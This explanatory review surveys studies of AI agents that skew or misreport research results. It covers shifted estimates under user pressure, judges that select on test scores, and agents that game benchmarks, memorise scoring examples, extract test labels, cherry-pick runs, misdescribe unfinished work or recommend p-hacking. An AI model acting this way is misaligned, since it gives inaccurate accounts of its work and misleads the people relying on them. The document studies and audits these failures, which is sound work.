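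Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all able to run code. In the neutral prompt, they asked the model to determine whether hospitals raised prices after a merger. In another, they said the user wanted to show that hospitals had raised prices, and in a third, that hospitals had not. They ran each prompt 30 times per model, or 15 for Google's models. They then repeated the experiment with the same numbers relabelled as retail sales, for 2,160 responses in all.

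For the models that did best on the neutral prompt, the reported effect tended to rise when the user wished for higher prices and fall when the user wished for no change. The drop was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Allen and Peterson conclude that the models most likely to get the right answer from a neutral prompt are often the easiest to steer away from it. They suggest that a more capable model can analyse the data in more ways and is better at inferring what the user would like to hear.

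The scoring complicates this conclusion because Allen and Peterson recorded "no effect" as an effect of zero. If a model estimated a rise of 2%, found it non-significant and told the user that there was no effect, this would count as a changed estimate, even though the model might have changed only its verdict. Some of the measured change could therefore be a change in verdict, like the one Alizadeh and colleagues saw in Claude Code's conclusions.

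The score for resisting pressure has a different weakness. For each department, it divides the change in the average estimate by the average estimate under the neutral prompt. An accurate model will estimate an effect close to zero in the three unaffected departments, and dividing by a number that small can make a trivial change look huge. The score is therefore least stable for the most accurate models. The average effects reported under each prompt don't have this problem, and they also change with the prompt in the strongest models. The evidence that a stated wish affects results is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and resistance.

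Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful analyst might present the findings charitably or suggest further analyses, but should not change the size or significance of the effect to suit the client. This is convincing for anyone who will treat the output as evidence. Still, the models may have understood a user's "I want to show" as a request for a persuasive case, in which case a clearer request could reduce the problem.

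### Pressure on the write-up alone

Balani and Panda tested only how an unnamed model reports finished results, not how it analyzes data. The model received a fixed summary of a study and one of four instructions: describe the results neutrally, assess them honestly, look only for weaknesses, or look as hard as possible for signs of a meaningful finding. Each summary described either a real effect, an apparent effect that response length could explain, a clear null result from 120 observations, or an inconclusive null result from only 24.

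They collected 30 responses for each combination, 480 in total. A language model given the correct interpretation judged whether each response had changed the substance, the tone or both. In the table, the first figure is the share of responses that changed the substance and the second is the share that changed the tone.

| Results in the summary | Neutral | Honest | Look only for weaknesses | Look for significance |
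|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 97% / 100% | 3% / 47% |
| Effect explained by response length | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 13% |
| Clear null result | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 7% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
| Inconclusive null result | 3% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 70% / 100% | 100% / 97% |

The instruction to find weaknesses undermined a true finding the most. The model argued that the sample size, the suspiciously uniform effects or the study's use of an AI judge made the result untrustworthy, though it did not dispute the numbers. Selective reporting can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one, which matters when a company or campaigner would prefer a null result.

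Most of the responses behind the 100% in the last column correctly noted that the sample was small but then described the result as a clean or credible null, although 24 observations could not rule out a real effect. They did not claim a positive effect, so the pressure to find significance made the reports wrong without pushing them in the direction the user wanted. When the result was a clear null, the same pressure produced no substantive errors.

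The table separates changes of tone from changes of substance more cleanly than the judge evidently did. Balani and Panda defined a change of tone as one that leaves the conclusion essentially correct, so a response should not receive both labels. Yet the judge gave both to nearly every response about the real effect under hostile instructions. A model told to discuss only weaknesses will write a one-sided report if it complies, and the judge then has to decide when one-sidedness becomes error. The contrast between columns is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Simply asking for an honest assessment kept errors of substance at zero for three of the four summaries.

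### Why a belief mattered in one experiment and not in another

The results of the immigration experiments are the hardest to reconcile, because the experiments used the same question and the same underlying surveys. Miao and colleagues conclude that stating a belief to an agent is enough to produce divergent findings, while Alizadeh and colleagues found no detectable shift in estimates. The table shows how these experiments and the others on analysis differ.

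| Experiment | Models | Direction in the prompt | How the agent reached its result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.4 in a repeat | A belief, with a reminder every round | 100 models over ten rounds, one reported | Opposing beliefs gave opposing estimates |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, belief prompt | Opus 4.7; GPT-5.5 | A belief at the start | A written plan first, all estimates reported | No detectable shift |
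| Alizadeh and colleagues, selective prompt | Opus 4.7; GPT-5.5 | An instruction to pick supportive results | The same | Little change in estimates, large change in Claude Code's verdicts |
| Asher and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, early 2026 | Growing pressure for significance | Reanalysis of four published null results | Estimates rose only when the request seemed legitimate |
| Allen and Peterson | 14 models, including Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | A wish for a particular result | One request, with code | Reported effects shifted, most clearly in strong models |

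The number of specifications can't explain much of the difference. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run under the neutral prompt. In the study by Miao and colleagues, the agents fitted 100 models each. If the estimates were independent, the largest of 53 would exceed the true value by about 2.3 standard errors and the largest of 100 by about 2.5. An agent searching for a supportive estimate would therefore have done nearly as well with 53 as with 100.

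The agents' freedom to respond to results probably matters more. Alizadeh and colleagues told them to write a plan of up to 750 words before running any analysis, then to carry it out as written without tuning the results. Claude Code delivered about 2.6 times as many models as its plans implied, but it made its main choices before it had any estimates. The closest equivalent in the other experiment is round one, when the agents had a belief but no results to react to, and Miao and colleagues found almost no gap there either. On this reading, both experiments suggest that a belief has little effect on the analyses an agent chooses in advance and a larger effect on how it responds to what it finds. This is an inference from comparing the two designs, since neither group tested it directly.

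The two groups also measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared the single model each agent chose to report, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run. Choosing which of 50 estimates to report doesn't change their average. The final choice can't be the whole explanation, though, because the average estimates in the persona experiment had already moved apart by round ten.

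Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their agents fewer choices. The agents had to cover all six welfare questions, focus on wealthy democracies, and report effects for both the stock and the flow of immigrants, so they could not drop the less convenient immigration measure. In the other experiment, the personas influenced the choice of measure. But the persona gap remained when Miao and colleagues fixed the outcome and the immigration measure, so these restrictions are unlikely to be enough to remove it by themselves.

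Both studies gave agents a belief, but their prompts differed in other ways. Miao and colleagues' personas also described a scientist who trusted their own judgment about which findings were credible and important, and the pro-immigration persona explicitly approached empirical analysis from its political perspective. The task instructions told the agent to recall its perspective at the start of every round and noted that different controls could change the sign of the main estimate. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once, before a long protocol that told the agent an earlier study had found no general effect. The persona prompts never asked for a particular result, but the repeated reminders may have contributed to the gap.

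Another difference is that Miao and colleagues compared agents given opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents given one belief with agents given none. If the two beliefs shift results equally far in opposite directions, the second comparison will show half the difference of the first, which is harder to detect with 20 runs.

The choice of model remains a possible explanation. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are newer than Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and better training could have made them less suggestible. However, the stronger models in Allen and Peterson's test yielded more, and Opus 4.7 yielded almost completely on its verdicts when the prompt told it to select. Model age alone also does not explain the results of the 4,946-run experiment on three datasets. Its agents ran on older models from 2025, yet positive and negative beliefs made only a modest difference to their verdicts,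 while explicit instructions to search made a large one.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same model the same personas under both procedures. Half of the agents would write a plan before seeing any results, and the other half would revise their analyses over ten rounds. Within each half, some agents would report every estimate and others only one. If the feedback explanation is right, the gap between personas should be small among agents that stick to a plan and report everything, and largest among those that revise freely and choose one result.

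## Agents that choose among their own machine-learning experiments

An agent can report selectively even when nobody has given it a belief or asked it for a particular result. Agents that do machine-learning research usually work inside a program that scores each experiment and keeps the best one. If test results affect that score, the program selects experiments post hoc, whatever the agent or its user intends.

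### How the program picks a winner

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three sets. They fit a model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and measure the chosen version's performance on the test set. The test set gives a fair estimate of that performance only if it played no part in the choice.

The simplest automated search is called autoresearch. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes it as trying one change after another and discarding any that doesn't raise the score. Such searches can be long. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents ran 1,197 trials in the main experiments, and no human chose the proposals or repaired the failures.

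Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, two open-source systems that also write up their results as papers, use a language model to judge their experiments. In Agent Laboratory (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), a module keeps a pool of its highest-scoring programs. It takes a program from the pool, edits or rewrites it, and runs the new version. The language model then scores the new version from 0 to 1 on how well it meets the research plan's goals, based on the plan, the code and the output. High-scoring programs replace the lowest-scoring ones in the pool.

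The AI Scientist-v2 (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) arranges its experiments in a tree, where each new experiment revises an earlier one. It works in four stages: building a working prototype, tuning it, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. A language model compares experiments on criteria such as performance, how training went and the quality of the plots. The best experiment from each stage becomes the starting point for the next.

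In both designs, the judge sees an experiment's results, which often include its accuracy on the test set. An experiment with a high test score looks successful, so the judge selects it, even though neither design tells the judge to choose by test score. The AI Scientist-v2 also repeats its selected experiments with new random seeds and reports the average. This reduces the effect of luck in training, but if the repeats use the same test items, an experiment that happened to suit those items will keep its advantage.

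### Swapping the test scores

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether the judges in these two systems respond to test results. They used each system's default models, with one exception: OpenAI's o3-mini replaced The AI Scientist-v2's coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been discontinued.

The experiment used an invented task so that the models could not have seen it in training. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a classifier using 20,000 training items, 5,000 validation items and 10,000 test items.

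Luo and colleagues took five experiments from the logs of each research project, choosing ones that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They showed the five to the system's judge and recorded which one it picked. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A judge that ignored test results would have made the same choices as before. For each system, they used 20 projects and ran both versions ten times per project.

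| Rank on training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original | The AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

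The judges in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 both used the test scores. The AI Scientist-v2 had never picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, but it picked that experiment in 49% of trials once the experiment also had the best test score of the five. Its judge compares all five experiments at once, whereas Agent Laboratory's judge scores them one at a time. Comparing the test scores side by side may have increased their influence, though the systems also differ in other ways.

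The paper's significance tests treat the 200 trials in each condition as independent, although they come from only 20 projects. This overstates the statistical certainty, but shifts this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The swap does not show how much selection inflates the results these systems normally report. An experiment that does poorly in training and validation but well on the test set suggests a bug, and a careful researcher would investigate before reporting it. Validation and test scores usually agree more closely, so selecting on either one will often pick the same experiment. If five classifiers each had a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, reporting the best score on 10,000 test items would overstate accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

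Both systems had instructions in the task prompt to tune their models on the validation data, but the judges still used test results. Instructing an agent to follow good practice may therefore not help if another part of the system picks the winner.

### Benchmarks, test data and metrics

Luo and colleagues also looked for three other faults and found more carelessness than favouritism. In the first test, they asked each system to choose four of 20 versions of the task, which had meaningless names and covered five levels of difficulty. Each version came with a reference score, presented as the best previous result, and easier versions had higher scores.

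When The AI Scientist-v2 was given the reference scores, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level. Without them, the figure was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from an even choice. Agent Laboratory's choices depended little on difficulty. In the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four versions on the list 82.4% of the time with reference scores and 79.6% of the time without them.

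Both systems chose their benchmarks before running any experiments, so they could not have picked the ones on which their own methods had done well. The prompt also asked them to explain how the benchmarks fitted "your algorithm's strengths", which encourages a favourable choice. Choosing an easy benchmark with a high reference score helps a system report high accuracy, but does not necessarily help it beat earlier work.

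The second test checked whether the systems trained on test data. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that even a classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels in training. They found no such case in 20 runs of each system. In a talk about the work, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems do peek at test data, but the paper reports that neither did.

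Some scores did exceed the limit, but in runs where the agent had not used the full original dataset. Agent Laboratory scored 71% in one run where the limit was 70%, after using only part of the dataset. The AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the limit in five runs and scored 100% in three of them. In those five runs it had taken a subsample of the data or made up a new dataset, which may not have contained the flipped labels. The finished papers did not always disclose this, so a reader could have seen 100% accuracy on a task where the best previous result was supposedly 80%.

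Agent Laboratory also used a synthetic dataset in one run, and the reason recorded in its logs was faster training or prototyping. A shortcut taken to save time can still lead to selective reporting, because a search that keeps high-scoring experiments will tend to keep those on easier data. Luo and colleagues likewise suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours such shortcuts.

The third test concerned the choice of metric. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to those with many different colours. They then corrupted the test labels in a way that lowered one metric more than the other. A system could have made its results look better by reporting only the higher score.

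Neither system consistently reported both metrics. When the prompt listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering of the two. When the prompt listed the colour metric first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist-v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs, and in 16 it reported neither and used other measures instead. Because the order of the list changed what Agent Laboratory reported, a user could exploit it without asking for anything improper.

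### One idea, several implementations

A program's score, even when measured correctly, can mislead a researcher who treats it as evidence about the idea behind the program. An agent can implement one idea as many programs, but it normally writes and tests only some of them. In *One Run Is Not an Idea*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much an idea's apparent success depends on which program the agent happened to write.

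A card described each idea, fixing the main mechanism but leaving ordinary details open. One card specified early stopping, which ends training when performance on reserved data stops improving. The agent still had to decide how much data to reserve, which measure to watch, and how long to wait for an improvement.

The study covered 13 classification tasks with four ideas each. DeepSeek v4 Pro implemented every idea three times under each of two setups, starting a fresh session each time. One setup limited it to four model calls, and the other was a coding session in which it could read and edit files. This gave 312 implementations. Ning and colleagues measured each program's accuracy relative to a standard baseline and reran the saved programs with different random seeds.

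To estimate how often a single implementation would pick the wrong idea, they found the best of the four ideas for each task using one implementation of each, then compared it with the best idea according to the average of the other two implementations. The table shows how often the two differed, along with the sources of variation within a task.

| Measure | Limited calls | Coding session |
|---|---|---|
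| Variation between ideas | 61% | 51% |
| Variation between implementations of the same idea | 33% | 45% |
| Variation between reruns of the same program | 6% | 4% |
| Decisions in which the winner changed | 25.6% (10 of 39) | 43.6% (17 of 39) |

If the scores were unrelated to the ideas, two random picks from four would differ 75% of the time. A single implementation is therefore informative but unreliable. Repeating an experiment with new seeds, a common robustness check in machine learning, would show only the smallest of the three sources of variation.

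In one case, which Ning and colleagues chose afterwards as an illustration, three valid implementations of the same idea scored 2.31% above the baseline, 0.46% above it, and 1.85% below it. Each implementation gave exactly the same result when rerun. A rival idea scored 0.46% above the baseline, so an agent that wrote only one implementation of the original idea would have preferred that idea if it wrote the first and dropped it if it wrote the third.

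The reversal rates are rough estimates, with 95% intervals of 7.7–46.2% and 20.5–66.7%. The average of two implementations is also an imperfect standard and may be wrong in some cases where the winners differ. Some of the variation between implementations comes from failures rather than reasonable choices, since nine of the 156 programs in each setup failed and counted as a 10% loss. The reversal rates stayed within 26–31% for the first setup and 36–44% for the second when the size of the penalties changed.

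Picking the wrong idea reduced accuracy only slightly, on average by about 0.3% and 0.7% of the baseline. A loss this small hardly matters to someone who only wants a working classifier, but it matters more for a paper that claims one method is better than another, or for an agent that uses the result to decide what to study next.

Selecting the best result makes a comparison more biased if an agent puts more effort into its own idea than into the alternatives. Suppose the scores for implementations of two ideas follow the same normal distribution, so neither idea is better on average. If the agent implements its own idea ten times and the rival once, its best program will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rival's. A fresh test set will not correct this, because the winning program may really be better, and the mistake is to credit the idea for a lead that came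 from the extra attempts.

### Choosing on validation data

The standard remedy for post-hoc selection is to choose the experiment using validation data and use the test set only once, after the choice is final. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent built at Meta that enforces a stricter form of this separation. The agent trains on 80% of the labelled data, uses 10% to guide the search, and saves the last 10% for choosing the final program. A separate process calculates the scores, and the agent never sees the labels in either of the smaller sets.

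Using Gemini 3.0 Pro, the agent competed in 30 past Kaggle competitions and placed on average at the 71.8th percentile of the leaderboards after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72. A comparison version, in which the agents split the data and reported scores themselves, reached the 56.8th percentile after 24 hours and did no better after 72. Separating the data therefore improved the research as well as the accuracy of the scores, because the agent stopped pursuing changes that only appeared to help.

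Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame those false leads mainly on lucky data splits and bugs, including one that produced perfect validation scores. They found little sign that the agent had overfitted the search data, because choosing the final program with that data worked almost as well as choosing it with the unseen data. They warn that this could change as agents get more computing power.

Overfitting does occur when validation data are scarce. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. It developed 34 methods using data from six models and saw only the validation error. That error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Reporting the final validation error would have understated the error on the seventh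 model by a factor of 400.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how this inflation depends on the amount of validation data. They had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions and solving maths problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of validation items. With 16 items, the final validation score was 13–20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 unused items. With 256 items, the gap was 1–5 points.

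Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve results over whole runs. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items that the search had never used removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points because the test set was so small.

The remedy also fails if a user launches many searches and reports only the one with the highest test score. Some newer systems do not separate the data at all. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a loop that uses the same evaluation set to find errors, choose models and decide when to stop. The paper acknowledges the risk of overfitting and recommends a separate test set for final reporting.

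### Newer agents

The models that Luo and colleagues tested are out of date. A more capable judge might disregard test scores, but the design flaw remains as long as the judge can see them. The studies of newer agents described here did not repeat the swap, so they leave open whether the percentages would be lower today. They did find that newer agents sometimes exploit the score they are told to improve.

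Anthropic had nine Claude agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. The agents were scored on the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovered. They reached 0.97 in five days, compared with 0.23 for existing methods that two researchers had spent seven days tuning. The agents also gamed the score in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method had no effect when Anthropic tried it on its production models. This may not be due to selection, since a method can also fail because the new models or tasks are different.

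In a project from August 2026, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly tried to improve scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods still reduced the targeted failures when Anthropic tested them on a benchmark held back from the search. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* explains that the company had recently learned that Claude can cheat by extracting test labels from a remote server and by cherry-picking results, so it had Claude Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 agent transcripts for cheating.

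Agents can behave very differently in the same loop. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared two frontier coding agents on recordings of Quran recitation. One favoured general solutions even when this lowered its score, while the other tried to minimise the measured error, partly by memorising the examples used for scoring. Each agent behaved this way in all its runs. When the researchers added a paragraph telling the agents about a held-out dataset, the memorising stopped and the large gap in scores disappeared.

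## Audits of papers and work sessions that agents produced

Most of the experiments described so far gave an agent an opportunity or a reason to select results. Auditors have also examined papers and work sessions from ordinary research tasks that were not designed to tempt the agent. Their headline figures are alarming, but most of them combine several kinds of fault. Some numbers in the papers are fabricated. Others are mismatched, meaning that they come from a real computation, but the paper attaches them to the wrong experiment or misdescribes how the agent got them. A study may also report every number correctly but have too little data to answer its question.

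An auditor can catch fabricated and mismatched numbers by comparing the paper with the agent's files. To catch selective reporting, the auditor also needs a record of the results that the paper omits.

### What 114 failed integrity checks contain

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of failures. The team asked ten scientists to propose follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents then wrote a paper on each of the 15 resulting problems. They had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit, and knew the criteria in advance.

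GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 papers four times. A paper passed the integrity check only if it met every integrity criterion, and 114 papers failed. The agent that ran on GPT-6 Astra, the same model as the grader, had 11 of its 15 papers pass, while GPT-5.6 Sol had six and Claude Opus 5.5 had four. None of the papers from the other six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, passed. The strict rule accounts for only a few of the failures, because 104 papers would still have failed if the check had required only 90% of the criteria.

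| Fault | Papers with the fault, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the baseline method | 15 |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

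A paper can have several of these faults, and none of the categories isolates selective reporting. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) came closer by examining the grader's released judgments by criterion. Of 2,376 integrity judgments, 469 were failures. Papers failed 52% of the judgments on whether they matched their code, 38% of those on whether their numbers could be traced to the files, and only 5% of those on selective reporting. In a typical failure, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

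Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and found 53 reported results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. The other six appeared nowhere in the files, but they were not necessarily invented. Some came from earlier literature, and others may have been calculations that the agent never saved. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are results that the agent did record, but for a different experiment, metric or run.

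One recurring error in the papers was reporting the result of a single random seed as the average over several seeds. This is an accidental mismatch if the agent copied the wrong line, but selective reporting if it chose the seed because the score was high. An auditor would have to compare the reported seed with the others, over many papers, to see whether the errors tend to favor the agent's method.

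The 5% figure is the closest thing to a measured rate of selective reporting in agents' papers, but it is a share of criteria, not of papers. It is also probably too low, because a grader can only notice an omitted result that left a trace. An agent that never logs its failed attempts can therefore pass a check for selective reporting more easily than one that logs them all. In 128 of the 135 papers, the agent failed to supply adequate versions of some required files. The required files included plans written before the final experiments, logs for each seed and records of attempted work.

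The figures also depend on the grader. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all four times on 90% of criteria. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both graders found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so bias towards its own work alone is unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's high score. Human experts have not settled the cases on which the graders disagree, so the true pass rate on this sample could be near either figure or outside both.

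Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 randomly chosen sessions and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch program left out one of the settings. It then built a completion check from the same faulty list, and the check reported that 41 of 41 experiments had finished. The four missing experiments had never started, so the agent can't have left them out because of their results, though the omission would look like selective reporting to a reader who knew the plan.

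GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, wrote its paper around unfavourable results and acknowledged the shortfall. Its method beat the baseline on one split of the data, but lost when fitted to the full dataset and did worse on all three new materials used to test it. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent stopped trying to improve the method. The reporting was candid, however, and a more persistent but less candid agent could have kept trying different splits until one gave a better result.

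### The same label for different faults

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relied on people for the final integrity judgments. The project, called ResearchArena, gave three coding agents short guidelines and had each write three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, for a total of 39 papers per agent at about $9 each. Two members of the team then examined every paper together with its code, outputs and reviews.

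The paper's summary gives a mismatch rate of 5% for Codex, 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code. These rates include only papers in which both the results and the experimental settings differed from the files. Many more papers had one mismatch or the other, according to the fuller counts on Zhang and colleagues' project page.

| Fault | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
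|---|---|---|---|
| Results differ from the files | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Settings differ from the files | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Both differ | 12 | 2 | 30 |
| Any mismatch | 28 of 39 (72%) | 5 of 39 (13%) | 39 of 39 (100%) |
| Fake references | 14 of 39 (36%) | 3 of 39 (8%) | 28 of 39 (72%) |

Zhang and colleagues call results that differ from the files "fabricated". The hand-checked sample from *Into the Unknown* suggests that many such numbers may instead come from another run, but the ResearchArena counts do not separate these from invented numbers. A nonexistent reference is a clearer case of invention. Other benchmarks also combine different faults. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite MLR-Bench (2025), which found "fabricated or invalidated" experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

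None of the ResearchArena categories covers results that an agent obtained but did not report. Codex's low rate therefore shows that it usually described its reported experiments correctly, but it may have left out others.

Codex's papers also show that a study can be reported accurately and still be poorly designed. Codex had the fewest mismatches, but its main weakness was running experiments too small to support much of a conclusion, and it presented many of its papers as pilot or feasibility studies. Claude Code ran broader experiments and took about twice as long, but more than five times as many of its papers had a mismatch. A single defect rate that counted small samples and false numbers together would make the two agents look more alike than they are.

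Because the agents differed so much, an average over all 117 papers would also be a poor guide to any one system. Each agent combined a particular model with its maker's own software, so the comparison can't show whether the model or the software caused the differences. Newer models may also behave differently. On the stricter test in *Into the Unknown*, the two newest OpenAI models passed 17 of 30 times, while Claude Opus 5 never passed and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4 of 15 times.

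### Where auditors did find selection

InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research organisation Epoch AI, provides a clear case of unprompted selective reporting. Agents had to invent a machine-learning technique that matched the improvement from a recent human paper their models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The best attempts achieved 15% of that improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

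According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' account of the full report, the agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. The task did not allow such selection, and without it little of the claimed improvement remained.

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset inflates results more than choosing one run overall. Suppose an agent trains the same model ten times and tests every copy on four datasets, and the scores have independent chance errors of equal size. If the agent keeps the copy with the best average, that average will overshoot by about 0.77 of the standard error on a single dataset. If it picks the best copy for each dataset, the average will overshoot by about 1.54 standard errors. Adding datasets reduces the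 first overshoot but not the second. A table in which the method wins on every dataset may look robust to a reader who doesn't know that each row comes from a different run.

Every score in such a table would match a real output file, so the paper could pass a ResearchArena-style check. Exposing the selection required reading the transcripts and recalculating the results without it. InnovationEval shows that recent agents report selectively without being prompted, but it compared them with one human innovation, so it does not show how often they would do so on other projects.

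Agents can also misread their results long before they write a report. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scored 119 existing agent runs from three benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks had results for individual experiments, so an agent's reading could be compared with the truth. One was a contest to train a small language model faster, and the other was a set of hardware-design tasks with a hidden grader.

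| How the agent read the result | Truly beat the run's best so far, training contest | Truly beat the run's best so far, hardware design | Later experiments built on it, training contest | Later experiments built on it, hardware design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No stated verdict | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

In the training contest, most of the claimed improvements were not real, yet the agents built on nearly all of them. In hardware design, a claimed improvement was no more likely to be real than a result the agent had not judged. The logs contain all the experiments, so these are errors of interpretation rather than selective reporting. But an agent that reported only its "improvements" would mislead readers even if it believed every one was real. These findings come from 310 experiments in eight runs of the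 contest and 150 experiments in hardware design, so a few unusual runs could have heavily influenced them.

Meta's agent analyses A/B tests, which are randomised tests of product changes, and the results guide real decisions. Daley and colleagues describe a design that makes it hard for the agent to report invented numbers. The language model chooses which procedures to run, but ordinary code calculates every quantity it reports. A template also rejects a formal report if any table or figure does not link to an output of that code.

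These restrictions do not prevent selection, because a correctly calculated result can still come from a badly chosen week. One experimenter asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another told the agent that removing a certain date would make the result significant, and asked it to look for valid reasons to remove it. Such prompts occasionally worked, and in some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The request for valid reasons resembles the respectable wording that got past coding agents' refusals in Asher and colleagues' experiment.

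Searching for a good week quickly inflates the false-positive rate. If the product change has no effect and the weekly results are independent, the chance that at least one of the four separate weeks in a four-week test is significant is 18.5%. Checking the 18 other seven-day periods, which overlap these weeks, raises the chance further.

Meta's session audits look for extensions of a running test, searches across metrics or time periods, and exclusions made after seeing the data. They cover users' requests as well as the agent's proposals, which matters because the user often starts the search. Under these audits, a user can look anywhere in the data when debugging a test, but should base a decision to launch a product on the metrics, success criteria and duration chosen before the test began.

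Daley and colleagues show that p-hacking occurs in commercial use, but they do not report how many sessions contained it, how often the agent refused, or whether any product launch depended on a selected result. An audit of sessions would also miss a user who asked the agent for a dozen innocent-looking results and later presented only selected ones.

### Searching 651 automated papers for signs of p-hacking

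Where nobody has kept the transcripts, an auditor can look for signs of selective reporting in a large collection of finished papers. The Social Catalyst Lab's APE project has produced such a collection by having agents estimate the effects of policies from real data and write complete manuscripts without human guidance. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) introduces economist Scott Cunningham's analysis of all 651 papers, for which he used Claude Code to extract the papers and OpenAI's models to analyse them. Although the title is about whether the agents p-hack, his introduction gives no rate of p-hacking, and he describes his main goal as finding out what rhetoric agents think people use to present policy evaluations. The collection is therefore more useful here for considering what an auditor could learn from such a search.

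A common method is to look for bunching, a jump in the number of results at the significance threshold, which also appears in published economics and political science articles. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, by Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, found significant bunching in economics papers when they were first submitted to a journal. Editors and reviewers had not yet chosen among these papers, so they could not have caused all of it. Similarly, if a project released every paper its agents wrote, any bunching would have to come from the agents or their instructions.

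A lack of bunching would be much harder to interpret. The research-methods blog Data Colada simulated two kinds of p-hacking, both of which raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%. In "slow" p-hacking, each analysis resembles the last, so the p-values are correlated (at 0.75 in the simulation) and change in small steps. In "fast" p-hacking, the p-values are unrelated, as they might be if a researcher compared a new pair of experimental conditions each time. Only slow p-hacking produced bunching, because a search that moves in small steps tends to end just under 0.05, whereas a fast one can jump from 0.36 to 0.001.

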